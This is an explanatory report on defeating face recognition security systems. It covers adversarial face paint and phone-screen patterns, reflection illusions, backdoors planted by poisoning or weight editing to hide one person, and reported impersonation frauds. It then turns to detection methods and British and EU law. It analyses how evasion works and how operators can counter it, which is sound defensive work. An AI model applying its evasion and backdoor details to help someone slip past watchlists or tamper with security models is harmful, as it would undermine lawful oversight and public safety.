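| IDiff-Face (synthetic training faces) | 98.6% | 90.7% | 78.7% |
| IResNet-50 | 99.4% | 95.7% | 80.1% |
| TransFace | 100% | 97.1% | 90.7% |
| SwinFace | 99.7% | 98.5% | 94.1% |
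| EdgeFace | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| IResNet-100 | 100% | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| IResNet-18 | 100% | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| Average | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% |

The results behind this average varied widely by model. The optimised pattern made FaceNet fail about half the time, but five of the ten models still succeeded more than 90% of the time. FaceNet is also the model used in the published tests of weight surgery and the surrogate in the makeup study, so much of what researchers know about evasion comes from a model that seems unusually easy to fool.

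It's less clear what makes the other models robust. The researchers credit transformers and the larger IResNets, which are conventional image networks. All three transformers did well, but size alone can't explain the IResNets' results, since the smallest IResNet did best of all and the middle-sized one lost nearly 20 points.

The study also shows that simulation can overstate how well a pattern works. Before painting anyone, the researchers had an AI image generator add the patterns to existing photographs. The most effective pattern cut average accuracy to 26.2% in those pictures, but only to 80.2% on real faces. The researchers argue that simulation still ranks the models and patterns in roughly the right order, but there are large exceptions. IResNet-100 was among the three weakest models in the generated pictures, at 11.7%, but was the second strongest with real people.

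The test conditions made recognition easier, because the photographs were sharp and evenly lit and each person's pictures came from the same day. The paint lowered the similarity scores noticeably, but often not below the match threshold. Street cameras produce lower scores even for unpainted faces, so the same drop might cause many more misses there. The researchers suggest that a large gallery with a strict threshold could have the same effect. They also report anecdotally that several participants could not unlock their phones with Face ID while painted, though a phone might refuse a painted face for reasons other than a low match score.

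A painted face stands out in a crowd. An officer beside the camera would notice the paint, just as they would notice a mask, and the paint is less effective than a mask at defeating the system.

### A phone screen and a commercial camera

Most of these experiments used models that anyone can download, but Leonenkova and colleagues attacked a commercial face recognition camera without knowing anything about its internals. They computed patterns on three surrogate models (ArcFace, CosFace and MagFace) and displayed them on a phone that the person held in front of part of the face. This is a physical attack because the camera has to capture the pattern from the phone's screen.

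Five volunteers each tried five personal patterns five times, giving 125 trials per method. A trial counted as a success if the camera reported an identity other than the volunteer's. The two versions of the new method succeeded in 56% and 48% of trials, while three earlier methods, shown on the same kind of screen, succeeded in 24% to 28%.

The camera still detected a face in these trials, so the failure was in recognition. The researchers state that the system still identified the person correctly with a blank screen or a random pattern, which suggests that covering part of the face was not enough to cause the failure. But they give no success rates for those controls, and with five volunteers, one or two unusual faces could shift the results considerably.

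The paper presents the attack as a threat to access control, where an authorised user would gain little by not being recognised. Someone on a watchlist would gain more, but they would have to get past the camera while holding up a phone, and the attack fails about half the time.

### A second face laid over the first

Light can also alter a face. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey, describes an experiment that projected patterns onto 50 people to attack two open-source systems and a commercial one, with and without knowledge of the model. *Ghost Attack* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026) uses a theatrical illusion in which a reflection makes a second face appear over the first. The added face misleads the extractor simply because it is a face. It contains no optimised pattern, so this isn't an adversarial example in the strict sense.

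The aim is mainly impersonation, and no live people took part. The researchers displayed photographs of 100 people on a laptop screen, recorded them with the reflection at various strengths, and ran the resulting 8,482 frames through five open-source models. They argue that tests on live people would not have changed their conclusions. That claim needs testing, because the face paint was much weaker on real people than in generated pictures.

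At a threshold that allows 5% of comparisons between strangers to match, the models still matched the original person in 37.3% to 61.9% of frames. Without the reflection, four of the models had missed nobody and the fifth, MagFace, had missed 14.81%. The illusion therefore caused a miss in roughly four frames out of ten for the first four models. MagFace missed the original person in 62.7% of frames, about 48 percentage points more than without the reflection. A 5% false match rate is far too lax for a watchlist, and a stricter threshold would raise these miss rates. (The paper also gives a separate "evasion success rate" of about 35% to 45%, but its definition is unclear.)

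In the same frames, the illusion was much better at hiding the original person than at passing them off as the intended one. MagFace matched the projected face in only 0.47% of frames, and no model exceeded 9.30%. An impersonator has to bring the embedding close to one particular face, whereas an evader only has to move it far enough from their own.

Several papers on physical attacks also claim to get past antispoofing, but the claims apply only to the particular checks that each team tested.

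## Would these attacks work against a security system in operation?

Some of these attacks would probably work, but much depends on the setting. A person who changes their appearance has the best chance on a street and the worst at a staffed border gate. An attacker who can get at the software could also hide someone on a street by tampering with the model. There appear to be no published tests of either approach on a police or border system in use, and no confirmed public cases of a backdoored security system missing a chosen person.

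Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) examined 94 attacks on camera systems of all kinds in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, and report that researchers still put most of their effort into altering image files. But someone attacking a system in use can seldom do that, according to *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*.

### A street, a border gate and a police search

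The table compares typical conditions. Individual systems vary.

| | Street watchlist | Staffed border gate | Retrospective police search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose and lighting | The passer-by chooses where to look, and the light varies | The traveller has to face the camera in steady light | Whatever the original camera recorded |
| Hats, glasses and makeup | The passer-by's choice | Staff can ask for accessories to come off | Whatever the person wore that day |
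| Images of the person | Dozens of video frames | A few, with retries | One still, or many frames if there is video |
| Human attention | Officers check alerts and may watch the crowd | An officer deals with failed matches | An investigator picks the image and reads the results |
| Access to the model | Through the supplier or the operator's computers | The same | The same, but the investigator may also try other software |

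On the street, the evader controls most of the conditions that affect recognition, but not the number or position of the cameras. Makeup in everyday colours would attract little attention, unlike face paint or a phone held against the chin.

A border gate opens for a wanted person travelling on their own passport only if the probe matches the passport photograph. If the authority also searches a watchlist with the same probe, the traveller needs that search to miss. Both stored photographs show the same face, so a change that lowers one score will usually lower the other. Makeup that cut the score of the woman in the earlier example from 0.62 to 0.25 against her watchlist photograph would probably lower her passport score by a similar amount. The gate would then send her to an officer, who could also look her up by name and passport number. If the watchlist had the stricter threshold, a score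 between the two thresholds would get her through, but she would have no way of knowing whether she had achieved it.

Weight surgery has the same drawback at a gate, because a hidden person no longer matches their own passport. When Zehavi and colleagues describe hiding someone at an airport, they mean from the surveillance cameras, which people can walk past without being matched. They also doubt that stickers and special accessories are useful at a border crossing, because these would look strange and staff may tell people to take off their glasses.

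In a retrospective search, the investigator has time to pick the clearest frame, mark the eyes by hand, search again with a different frame and read down the list of candidates. As with altered photographs, they can also repeat the search years later with a newer model, and the evader cannot change their makeup in a recording that the police already hold. Searching with a second product would also get round tampering with the first product's weights, because the hidden person's face looks normal in the recording. The evader's main advantage is that the image may be so poor that the search would have failed anyway.

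### How many chances the camera gets

A video camera takes many pictures of each passer-by, so a change that works in nearly every frame can still fail over a whole walk. If each frame has a probability *p* of matching and the frames are independent, then:

chance of no match in *n* frames = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In the makeup experiment by Guetta and colleagues, the system matched the wearer in 1.22% of frames. At that rate, the chance of no match over 100 frames would be 0.9878¹⁰⁰, or about 29%. The system would therefore recognise the wearer at least once in about 71% of 100-frame walks, even though the makeup works in almost 99% of frames.

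The same calculation applies to weight surgery. Suppose 2.5% of a hidden person's image pairs still match, and the system compares each of ten frames with three reference photographs. The chance that none of the 30 comparisons produces a match is 0.975³⁰, or about 47%.

Real frames are not independent. The cameras in the makeup experiment recorded ten frames a second, and a face changes very little in a tenth of a second. If all 100 frames were identical, the chance of no match would be the same as for a single frame, 98.8%. The true chance should lie between 29% and 98.8%. The results for individual participants suggest a figure near 60%, since the system never recognised 12 of the 20 people in any frame. For the other eight, the published rates imply walks of roughly 70 to 115 frames, so 100 is a fair number to use.

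The matches also came in clusters. Seven of those eight people matched on only one of the two cameras. The man whom the makeup hid least well matched in about 6 of his 115 frames, all from the same camera. If everyone had shared the 1.22% rate and the frames had been independent, the chance of him getting at least that many matches would have been about 0.3%. Some faces, angles or makeup jobs were evidently worse for evasion than others. A second camera with a different view is therefore probably more likely to catch an evader than another hundred frames from the first.

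To reduce false alarms, the researchers had set the system to flag a person only after recognising them in seven frames, which helped people avoid being caught. All 20 people evaded the system while wearing the optimised makeup, one by a single frame. If one matching frame had been enough, the system would have caught eight of them.

Operators who require several matches help evaders in the same way. In the weight surgery example, each frame has about a 7.3% chance of matching at least one of the three reference photographs. Over ten frames, the chance of an alert is 53% if the operator requires one matching frame, but 16% if the operator requires two. These figures still assume that matches are independent, and they illustrate the trade-off but don't predict how a particular police system would perform.

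### Could an attacker reach the model?

Zehavi and colleagues' supply-chain scenario depends on developers building security systems from public models. They argue that developers have a strong incentive to do so, because training a good model takes powerful hardware and a lot of data. Guetta's team built the system in their corridor this way, using a version of ArcFace that anyone can download, and a small company making an entry system for offices might well do something similar.

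Police and border agencies tend to buy from specialist vendors. British forces have used products from NEC and Corsight. In the United States, the AI Incident Database's *Facial recognition technology* page lists NEC as the developer in an incident involving Mobile Fortify, which a Border Patrol agent allegedly used to identify a legal observer near Minneapolis in January 2026. These products are closed, so an outsider can't upload a tampered version for an agency to pick. But a vendor may have built its product from a public model, and a customer can't rule that out unless the vendor discloses where the model came from.

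In 2023 the French company Mithril Security showed that it is possible to tamper with published models. It edited an open language model to give a false answer to a particular question, then uploaded it to the sharing site Hugging Face under a name resembling the original developer's. The edit left the rest of the model's behaviour largely unchanged, which makes it close to what Zehavi and colleagues propose for faces. But Mithril meant the demonstration as a warning, and it does not show that anybody has put a tampered face model into a security product.

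An attacker could instead break into the vendor's systems. Hack Liberty's *Case Studies Page*, a copy of early case studies from the research organisation MITRE, describes a security lapse at Clearview AI, which sells face searches to police. The company protected its source code repository with a password, but the repository's settings let anyone register an account. An outside researcher got in and found working credentials, copies of the company's applications and keys to cloud storage holding 70,000 video samples.

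The case study overstates the risk when it claims that someone with access to the training data could have made the deployed model misclassify whatever they liked. It doesn't establish that the videos were training data, or that the keys allowed anyone to change them. Even if both were true, the attacker would have had to wait for Clearview to retrain its model, and nobody appears to have demonstrated poisoning an open-set model to miss one person. Still, a stranger did get hold of a face recognition vendor's production credentials, which supports the researchers who worry about access to weights.

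In another case in the collection, which doesn't concern faces, Microsoft's security staff attacked one of the company's own internal services as an exercise. With an ordinary valid account, they found the model file and the data needed to train it. They used the file to work out inputs that would fool the service, but didn't alter the model. Someone with permission to overwrite the file would have had the access that weight surgery requires.

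The recognition equipment on site may be easier to reach than the vendor. Trend Micro's *Exploitable Flaws Found in Facial Recognition Devices* describes exploitable flaws in each of four device models that control entry to buildings. An attacker with full control of such a device has simpler options than editing weights, such as deleting a reference image or opening the door. In *MITRE ATLAS*, a talk on recent malicious attacks, Liaghati (2025) included some on the computers that host AI systems rather than on the models themselves. Weight surgery would make sense mainly for an attacker who wants the system to keep missing one person for months without anyone noticing.

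### What has happened outside the laboratory

MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of reported attacks on AI systems. Most of the face recognition cases in ATLAS and similar collections involve impersonation.

The largest case is a tax fraud in China, with losses that MITRE (2023) puts at over $77 million. MITRE calls it an adversarial attack on a facial recognition system, and AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists it under adversarial examples. According to AVID, two people created a shell company, got into the local government's tax system and sent invoices to supposed clients, starting in 2018. But in MITRE's early account, the attackers used no optimised pattern. They bought photographs and identity details, turned the photographs into videos with blinking eyes, and used a modified phone to feed the videos to the system in place of the camera's picture. The recogniser correctly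 matched the face in the video to its owner, but that person wasn't in front of the camera.

A case in Wenzhou, China, involved less equipment. The OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, says that local government employees wore printed masks of absent colleagues' faces to clock in for them. Surveillance cameras recorded the employees.

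Other impersonations were tests. *Airport and Payment Facial Recognition Systems Fooled by Masks and Photos* (Roberts, 2019) reports that the AI company Kneron tricked public terminals, which Holmes says included a border checkpoint in China. An AI Incident Database entry collects news stories about people who claimed to have unlocked Apple's Face ID with masks. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a test in which the biometrics firm iProov passed a remote identity check by replacing the camera feed with a swapped face. Kneron and iProov work in the field, so they have a commercial interest in publicising weaknesses. None of these tests shows that the same systems would miss a person on a watchlist.

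Ordinary disguise rarely appears in these collections, presumably because people don't report a robber's hood as a failure of AI. The closest case involves ID.me, a company that checks identities for US government agencies. According to PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes ATLAS records, a man used stolen identities and photographs of himself in wigs to obtain fake driving licences. He then uploaded the licences with selfies, and the software matched the two. He made at least 180 fraudulent claims for unemployment benefits, had dozens approved and received at least $3.4 million. The Daily Beast's *Wig-Wearing Jersey Guy Scammed Facial-Recognition Company Used by Feds Out of $900K* appears to describe the same man but gives a lower figure, from federal prosecutors.

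ID.me's face comparison gave the right answer, since the licence and the selfie showed the same man. The fraud worked because the name on the licence belonged to somebody else, not because the wigs defeated the comparison. The wigs might have helped him avoid a match if ID.me had searched all its earlier selfies for the same face, but the published accounts don't say whether it ran such a search.

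The clearest ATLAS case of an optimised physical attack on face recognition is an exercise by MITRE staff. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* describes how they attacked a commercial service through a valid account, using a surrogate model to design a visible patch. The early case study adds that they had first identified which people the service could recognise. A person on a police watchlist would not have an account or a list of the people the system could recognise. The team was also trying to make the service return a particular wrong identity, so the case is partly one of impersonation, despite the word "evasion" in its title. Leonenkova and colleagues, who fooled a commercial camera with a phone screen, were also researchers, and they reported their findings to the manufacturer.

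(It would be hard to count such cases by category even with better records. MITRE's *Physical Countermeasures*, the entry that defines this type of attack, covers printed adversarial patterns, disguises, decoys and laser pointers alike.)

None of the face recognition cases in these collections involves a model that somebody altered to miss a chosen person. But the collections are patchy. The AI Incident Database's page on facial recognition technology lists only two incidents, both about US agents who allegedly used surveillance to identify people observing immigration enforcement. The Face ID masks appear elsewhere in the database. A police force or an intelligence service could also know of a case and keep it secret.

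### Why the lack of reports proves little

Impersonation tends to leave evidence. The Chinese tax case left false invoices and missing money, and footage from Wenzhou showed employees holding up masks. When a watchlist camera misses someone, no money disappears and nobody has a reason to look at the footage. So we would expect incident databases to contain far more impersonation than evasion, even if the two were equally common.

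The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that this attack is rare. Suppose that attackers had planted this kind of backdoor in ten security systems, and that each case had a 5% chance of becoming public. The real figure is unknown, so the 5% is only illustrative. The chance that we would have heard of none is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If we had initially thought ten cases and no cases equally likely, hearing of none would lower the probability of ten from 50% to about 37%. If each case had a 50% chance of becoming public, as might be true of large frauds, hearing of none would lower that probability to about 0.1%. The difficulty and limited appeal of the attack are better reasons to think it is rare.

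Police may discover a miss by accident. For example, they might arrest a wanted woman and learn from her phone that she had walked past their cameras five times that month without an alert. But ordinary failures could explain this. If the passes were independent, five misses in a row would happen by chance about 3% of the time at the 49.3% miss rate in the Cambridge trial with actors, and about 1 time in 70,000 at the 10.7% rate in the laboratory's street test. The police would need to know how often their own system misses people in that street to decide whether five misses were suspicious.

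## How can an operator detect a manipulated model or a concealed identity?

An operator can probably best find one hidden person by running a search with a second photograph of each person on the watchlist and investigating every miss. This follows from how the attacks work, but nobody appears to have published a trial of it. Researchers have tested several other checks, almost always on backdoors that let one person pass as another. Most of these checks catch some attacks but also flag innocent faces.

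### Why an accuracy test overlooks one person

Suppose a gallery holds 10,000 people and a tester searches for each person once, using a new photograph. A clean model misses 100 of them, a miss rate of 1%. If an attacker then hides one person, the model misses at most 101, so the rate rises to no more than 1.01%.

A tester would not notice an increase of 0.01 percentage points in the miss rate, because the number of misses would vary by about ten either way from one set of photographs to the next. The tester would need roughly four million searches to tell such a small rise from chance. Even then, the test would have to include the hidden person, which is unlikely with a public collection such as LFW.

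Ten searches for the concealed person would be enough to detect the manipulation, because a model that misses 1% of ordinary photographs would almost never miss the same person ten times in a row by chance. But the operator doesn't know whom to search for.

### Signatures and records of origin

A supplier can sign a model file with a secret key, and the operator can check the signature with the matching public key. If anyone changes even one weight afterward, the check fails. This catches an intruder who edits the model on the operator's computers or swaps an update in transit, and it causes almost no false alarms.

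A valid signature shows only that the file hasn't changed since the supplier signed it. A supplier who unknowingly builds a product on a tampered public model will sign the tampered weights.

A record of the model's origin covers part of this gap. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, 2024) lists the openings an attacker might use: outside computers hired for training, third-party datasets, ready-made models, and an insider on the development team. A useful record would name the source at each of these points and give the hash of every file the supplier started from. The operator can use it to identify which original to compare the product with, although it can't prove that a source was honest.

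### Traces in the weights

Zehavi and colleagues propose a test for weight surgery that needs only the model's last layer. It checks the rank of the layer's weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions in which the layer's output can vary. Training is noisy, so an ordinary layer usually has the highest rank its size allows. Weight surgery removes one direction, which lowers the rank by one.

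Suppose a small layer has two outputs, with weights in the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2. Removing one direction from the output could change the rows to (0.5, −1) and (−0.5, 1). None of the new weights is zero or looks odd at a glance, but the second row is now the first with its signs reversed, so the rank is 1. In FaceNet, the rank would fall from 512 to 511.

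Zehavi and colleagues confirmed by experiment that the edit leaves this trace and barely affects the layer's other singular values, which measure how strongly the layer responds in each direction. They also found a way for an attacker to evade the test, so a model that passes may still have been edited.

The paper describing the singular-value test doesn't report how often unmanipulated models would fail it. Bowditch and colleagues examined models whose embeddings use only part of the available space. Such a model might have many singular values close to zero, and the tester would have to decide how close to zero is suspicious.

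A tester who has the original model can also subtract the edited matrix from the original. In the example, both rows of the result are (1.5, 2), so the change has a rank of 1, whereas ordinary fine-tuning usually changes a layer in many directions. This test follows from the mathematics, but there seems to be no published trial of it. Some legitimate fine-tuning methods also make low-rank changes, and further training after the edit would make the low rank harder to detect.

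If no original is available, the tester can compare the model with a group of models known to be clean. Unnervik (2024) did this in *Performing and Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms*, studying how the weights of clean models are distributed and treating an unknown model as suspect if its weights did not fit that distribution.

All these tests require access to the weights, which police forces and border agencies seldom have, so the vendor or an independent laboratory would have to run them. Eight of the ten earlier detection methods that Unnervik and colleagues reviewed also needed the model's internals, and researchers had evaluated only one of the ten on open-set recognition.

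### Testing each person on the watchlist

An operator can check for a concealed identity without access to the model's weights. For each person on the watchlist, staff run a search with a photograph that isn't in the gallery and note whether the system returns the right name.

With 10,000 people and an ordinary miss rate of 1%, about 100 people would fail this test for innocent reasons, along with the hidden person. Staff could then test two more photographs of each person who failed. If misses were independent, someone with an ordinary 1% miss rate would fail both about once in 10,000 tries, while a person hidden by weight surgery would do so about 94% of the time. Real misses are not independent, because a bad reference photograph causes repeated misses, but the operator needs to know about bad reference photographs too.

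Further comparisons help find the cause. The expected results in the table are inferred from how each fault works, not taken from experiments.

| Fault | New photograph against the reference image | Two new photographs against each other | New photograph against the reference image, in another supplier's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight surgery | No match | No match | Match |
| Poor reference photograph | No match | Match | Probably no match |
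| Reference photograph altered to mislead the model | No match | Match | Possibly a match |
| Backdoor that needs a trigger | Match | Match | Match |

A backdoor with a trigger passes every comparison because nobody in the test photographs is wearing the trigger.

A supplier could narrow the cause down further by comparing two photographs of the same person inside the model. Weight surgery leaves the earlier layers intact, so if the photographs match just before the last layer but not in the final embedding, the last layer is probably the cause.

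The test requires a second photograph, and police may have only one picture of a wanted person. A brightened or cropped copy is no substitute. Weight surgery removes what a person's different photographs have in common, but a copy also shares the original's lighting, pose and expression, so the two would probably still match. Staff would also have to repeat the test whenever they add a name or install an update. The test cannot help with people whom the police have not yet identified.

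Walk-through trials with volunteers, like the National Physical Laboratory's, test the whole system, including the camera and the face detector. With 300 walks and a true miss rate of 10%, the measured rate would usually be within about 3.5 percentage points of the true one. The trials give the operator the ordinary miss rate for that street. Without it, a wanted person's repeated misses are hard to interpret. Volunteers could also walk past again in hats, dark glasses or makeup to show how much each lowers the recognition rate. These trials won't expose a backdoor aimed at someone other than the volunteers.

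### A second model from another supplier

The operator can run two models from different suppliers and raise an alert if either finds a match. Suppose each model normally misses people on the watchlist 10% of the time, but an attacker has tampered with the first so that it misses one person 97% of the time. If the two models' errors were independent, the pair would miss that person 9.7% of the time (0.97 × 0.10), slightly less often than the second model alone. The pair would miss other people on the list only 1% of the time (0.10 × 0.10).

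Running a second model requires a second licence and twice the computing, and it can produce up to twice as many false alerts. The protection also depends on the models having separate origins. If two suppliers adapted the same tampered public model, their products could miss the same person, which is another reason to ask for a record of each model's origin.

Unnervik and colleagues developed a more sensitive comparison, called model pairing, which doesn't use the gallery. Both models process the same face, but they encode faces differently, so their embeddings can't be compared directly. A translator, a single linear layer, converts the first model's embedding into the form the second model uses, and the software calculates the cosine similarity between the two. A low score means that the embeddings don't match even after translation, and it triggers an alarm. The translator needed only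 about 13,000 unlabelled pictures and trained in seconds on an ordinary graphics card.

To test the method, the researchers poisoned the training data of copies of FaceNet to plant backdoors, so that one chosen person would pass as another when a pattern was digitally added to their face. They kept the 29 copies in which the backdoor worked well and paired them with a clean FaceNet, another backdoored FaceNet or a clean model from the InsightFace project. The table summarises ten combinations of pairing and pattern. The first column gives the share of ordinary images that the operator will accept being flagged by mistake, which sets the alarm threshold.

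| Ordinary images flagged by mistake | Images with the trigger that raised no alarm, on average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 58.6% | 14.5% to 91.3% |
| 1% | 22.1% | 0.6% to 49.3% |
| 5% | 4.0% | 0% to 12.8% |

For every 10,000 faces checked, the three settings would produce about 10, 100 and 500 false alarms. A busy street camera could check that many faces in a day, and very few of them, if any, would belong to somebody using a backdoor. The researchers also set the thresholds on high-quality portraits, and two models probably disagree more often about a blurred face in a crowd.

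Anything unusual on the face adds to the false alarms. At the 5% setting, pairs of models without backdoors raised an alarm for 13% to 31% of faces with a pattern.

Le Roux and colleagues think model pairing would also work against the all-to-one attacks they studied, though they didn't test it. The model-pairing results don't support their objection that the method needs at least one model known to be clean. When each model had a different backdoor, the method missed 31.2% of images with the larger pattern and 12.2% of those with the smaller one at the 1% setting, which is within the range for the other pairs. An operator does need to trust one of the models to work out which is at fault, because the alarm shows only that they disagree.

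Nobody seems to have tried model pairing on weight surgery. It should work in principle, because the tampered model would place the hidden person's face almost at random while the clean model placed it normally. The pair would tend to raise an alarm each time that person passed, even if the operator didn't know who the attacker had hidden. But the operator would have to track which faces caused repeated disagreement to tell these alarms from hundreds of false ones.

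### Looking for a trigger

Many backdoor detectors look for the trigger. Some search for a small pattern that pushes many different images towards the same answer. Others randomly alter the incoming image and check whether the answer stays unusually steady, which might mean a trigger is controlling it.

Weight surgery gives these methods nothing to detect, because the fault responds to a person's ordinary face. Zehavi and colleagues conclude that the existing defences would probably fail, but they based this on how the defences work and did not run them.

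Trigger detection is still useful against poisoned training data. *From Detection to Correction* tests whether vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures, can detect triggers. The researchers asked five commercial models whether a face picture contained anything suspicious, such as a sticker, unnatural makeup or glasses that looked digitally inserted. They counted a picture as poisoned if at least three models flagged it.

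The vote caught all 27 poisoned pictures in two collections of celebrity photographs and wrongly flagged 6 of the 173 clean ones, or about 3.5%. The headline claim of 100% accuracy covers only the poisoned pictures, and with so few of them, the true miss rate could still be as high as 10%.

The models' accuracy varied widely. On one collection, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged nearly half the clean pictures and missed three of the ten poisoned ones. GPT-4.1 made no mistakes on either collection, so it did better than the vote. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

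The method's second step repairs flagged pictures by adjusting each one until a clean classifier gives the person's true name. The researchers report that this always worked, but it requires the true name as an input. A labelled training set includes that name, assuming the labels are right, but at a camera the name is what the system is meant to determine.

A detector of this kind could also look for altered faces on the street, but that would be harder. The researchers' question lists lipstick, blush and eyeshadow as possible signs of tampering if they look unnatural, and many people in a crowd wear them. Even at the 3.5% rate, the detector would raise 350 false alarms for every 10,000 people.

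Some defences try to weaken the trigger by disturbing the image. *Resurrecting Trust in Facial Recognition* adds noise to pictures that a separate model has flagged as poisoned. This cut the attack success rate to 20% or less and reduced accuracy by up to 2.4%. According to *From Detection to Correction*, a defence called RAB, which has a mathematical guarantee, reduces accuracy by 6% to 16%. Even the smaller loss could cause an operator to miss many more people than the one an attacker was trying to hide.

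### Stopping the backdoor during training

A developer who controls the training can try to keep the model from learning the backdoor. Le Roux and colleagues advise developers to use large datasets with many identities and to limit the number of images per person. Their all-to-one backdoor still worked when one image in 2,000 was poisoned, which in a set of a million images means 500 poisoned pictures under one name. A limit of 100 pictures per person would reduce the rate to one in 10,000, at which the backdoor failed.

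Early Identity Pruning is a defence against poisoned training data. A trigger is usually much simpler than a face, so a model tends to learn a poisoned identity sooner than the others. The defence therefore removes ten of the identities the model learns fastest early in training, one at a time. In tests on five different extractors, the attack's success rate fell to zero within the first 3,000 batches, and the protected models were about as accurate as normal ones.

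In these tests, nine of the ten removed identities were innocent. That is a small cost for a training set with thousands of people.

The defence relies on a trigger that always goes with the same name. It would probably not stop an attacker who spread false names at random, because the model would not learn any of those identities quickly. It also does not protect against edits made after training. For antispoofing models, Le Roux and colleagues recommend existing defences from image classification but did not test these in their pipelines.

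### Detecting an altered face at the camera

If the person has changed their appearance, the model is working as designed, and the operator has to use antispoofing to look for signs of the change. Unnervik and colleagues explain that the formal definition of a presentation attack covers attempts to avoid a match with one's own reference image as well as attempts to pass as somebody else.

Researchers have concentrated on detecting printed photographs and replayed videos. Le Roux and colleagues trained two clean antispoofing models on a large collection of such fakes, and the models had equal error rates of 2.8% and 4.5%. At an equal error rate, the share of live faces a model rejects equals the share of fakes it accepts. If one of 10,000 passers-by wore a disguise, and the better model could detect it as reliably as it detects a printed photograph, an officer would have to check about 280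 innocent people to find the disguised person.

Antispoofing software probably couldn't detect optimised makeup as reliably as a printed photograph. A photograph differs from a live face in texture and depth over its whole surface, while a person in makeup still has real skin and a real face. NIST's 2023 evaluation of antispoofing software scored evasion separately from impersonation for this kind of reason. It tested 82 algorithms on nine types of attack, and none detected all nine.

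Some systems also have a quality check that rejects blurred or badly lit faces. Le Roux and colleagues added one to a pipeline and found that it accepted 90% of faces with a small patch and 79% of faces with a larger pattern resembling a mask. A quality check therefore offers little protection against a partly covered face. (The rest of that experiment is hard to interpret. More of the attacks with patches got through the full system with the extra check than without it, which shouldn't happen if nothing else had changed.)

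Another option is adversarial training, which makes the recogniser less sensitive to alterations by training it on altered faces labelled with the right names. The best evidence for it in the experiments described so far is the extractor that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained to overcome Fawkes and LowKey. However, they knew which tools they were defending against, and a model trained on existing face paint designs might still fail on a new style of makeup. Adversarial training raises no alarms of its own, but it can reduce accuracy on ordinary faces, so the operator would need to measure the miss rate again afterwards.

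### What a human reviewer can add

Patterns or altered weights that mislead a model don't usually mislead a person. An investigator who sees the right photograph in a list of candidates may recognise the face even if the model gave it a low score. But on a live system, officers normally review only the alerts, so they don't see the people the system missed.

To put more of those people in front of a reviewer, the operator has to lower the threshold or lengthen the list. Based on the laboratory's results for the Police National Database software, lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 would find 71 more people in every 1,000 searches for someone in the gallery. It would also produce false matches in 27 of every 1,000 searches for someone who isn't in the gallery, and a reviewer would have to reject every one. A street watchlist is much smaller than that gallery, which reduces the rate of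 false matches, but almost nobody who walks past is on it.

Longer lists have a similar drawback. In Cherepanova and colleagues' test of Fawkes on Rekognition, a reviewer who checked all 50 candidates without error would have found the right person in 17 more searches out of 100 than one who checked only the first, but would have had to look at 49 wrong faces in each. Against LowKey, even that reviewer would almost never have found the right person.

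## What do law and policy require of facial recognition in security?

Most rules on facial recognition control when police and border agencies may use it, and few require anyone to protect it from manipulation. The most specific of those few, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, won't apply until December 2027. Britain still has no statute dedicated to police use of facial recognition, though the government has promised one. EU law forbids most live identification by police, while the United States relies on agency rules and state laws that vary.

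### The High Court ruling on London's cameras

British police forces use live facial recognition under common-law powers, data protection law and human rights law, and each force writes its own policy. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the High Court ruled in April on whether the Metropolitan Police's policy was clear enough to count as law.

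The claimants were Shaun Thompson, the campaigner whom police stopped by mistake in February 2024, and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The software had matched Thompson to his brother, who was on the watchlist. The Met had already agreed to pay Thompson to settle his claim about the policy in force when officers stopped him. The ruling concerns the policy that replaced it in September 2024.

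The European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law". People must be able to read the rules and foresee roughly how officers will apply them. A policy fails this test if it gives officers so much discretion that the outcome depends on what they want. The claimants argued that the Met could, in practice, put its cameras in almost any busy part of London.

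The judges disagreed. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the policy allows only three uses: at hotspots for crime or missing persons, at events and important sites for security, and at places where intelligence suggests a particular wanted person will be. It also limits who may go on a watchlist and requires senior authorisation and a proportionality assessment for every deployment. The Court of Appeal had ruled against South Wales Police in 2020 because that force's policy lacked clear criteria for whom to list and where to put the cameras. Liberty ran that earlier case for Ed Bridges and, in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, calls it the world's first legal challenge to the technology.

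The ruling settles less than its reception suggested. The claimants did not argue that the Met's use was disproportionate, and they brought no claim under the public sector equality duty. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered, including whether the results justify scanning so many people. The judges refused to admit an expert's reports partly because the reports dealt with the cameras' reach or effectiveness, which had no bearing on whether the policy was lawful. A policy could therefore pass the same test whatever share of wanted people the cameras found.

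### The statute the government has promised

The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) ran from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026 and promised a response within 12 weeks, but the response took about 38 weeks. Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality* reports 13,845 submissions. According to the government's summary, which the article quotes, a consistent theme was that police should use the technology exceptionally and only when less intrusive methods would not work.

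On 4 November 2026, the government published its plan for a specific law on police use of facial recognition. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes the main terms. Use would have to be proportionate and led by intelligence, so police would scan an area only when they believe wanted people could be there. Independent testers would have to check the software for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog would oversee the police and help write a statutory code of practice, and a separate code would cover shops and other businesses. The formal response, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), adds that the framework will also apply to other public bodies and that the watchdog will take over the work of several existing regulators.

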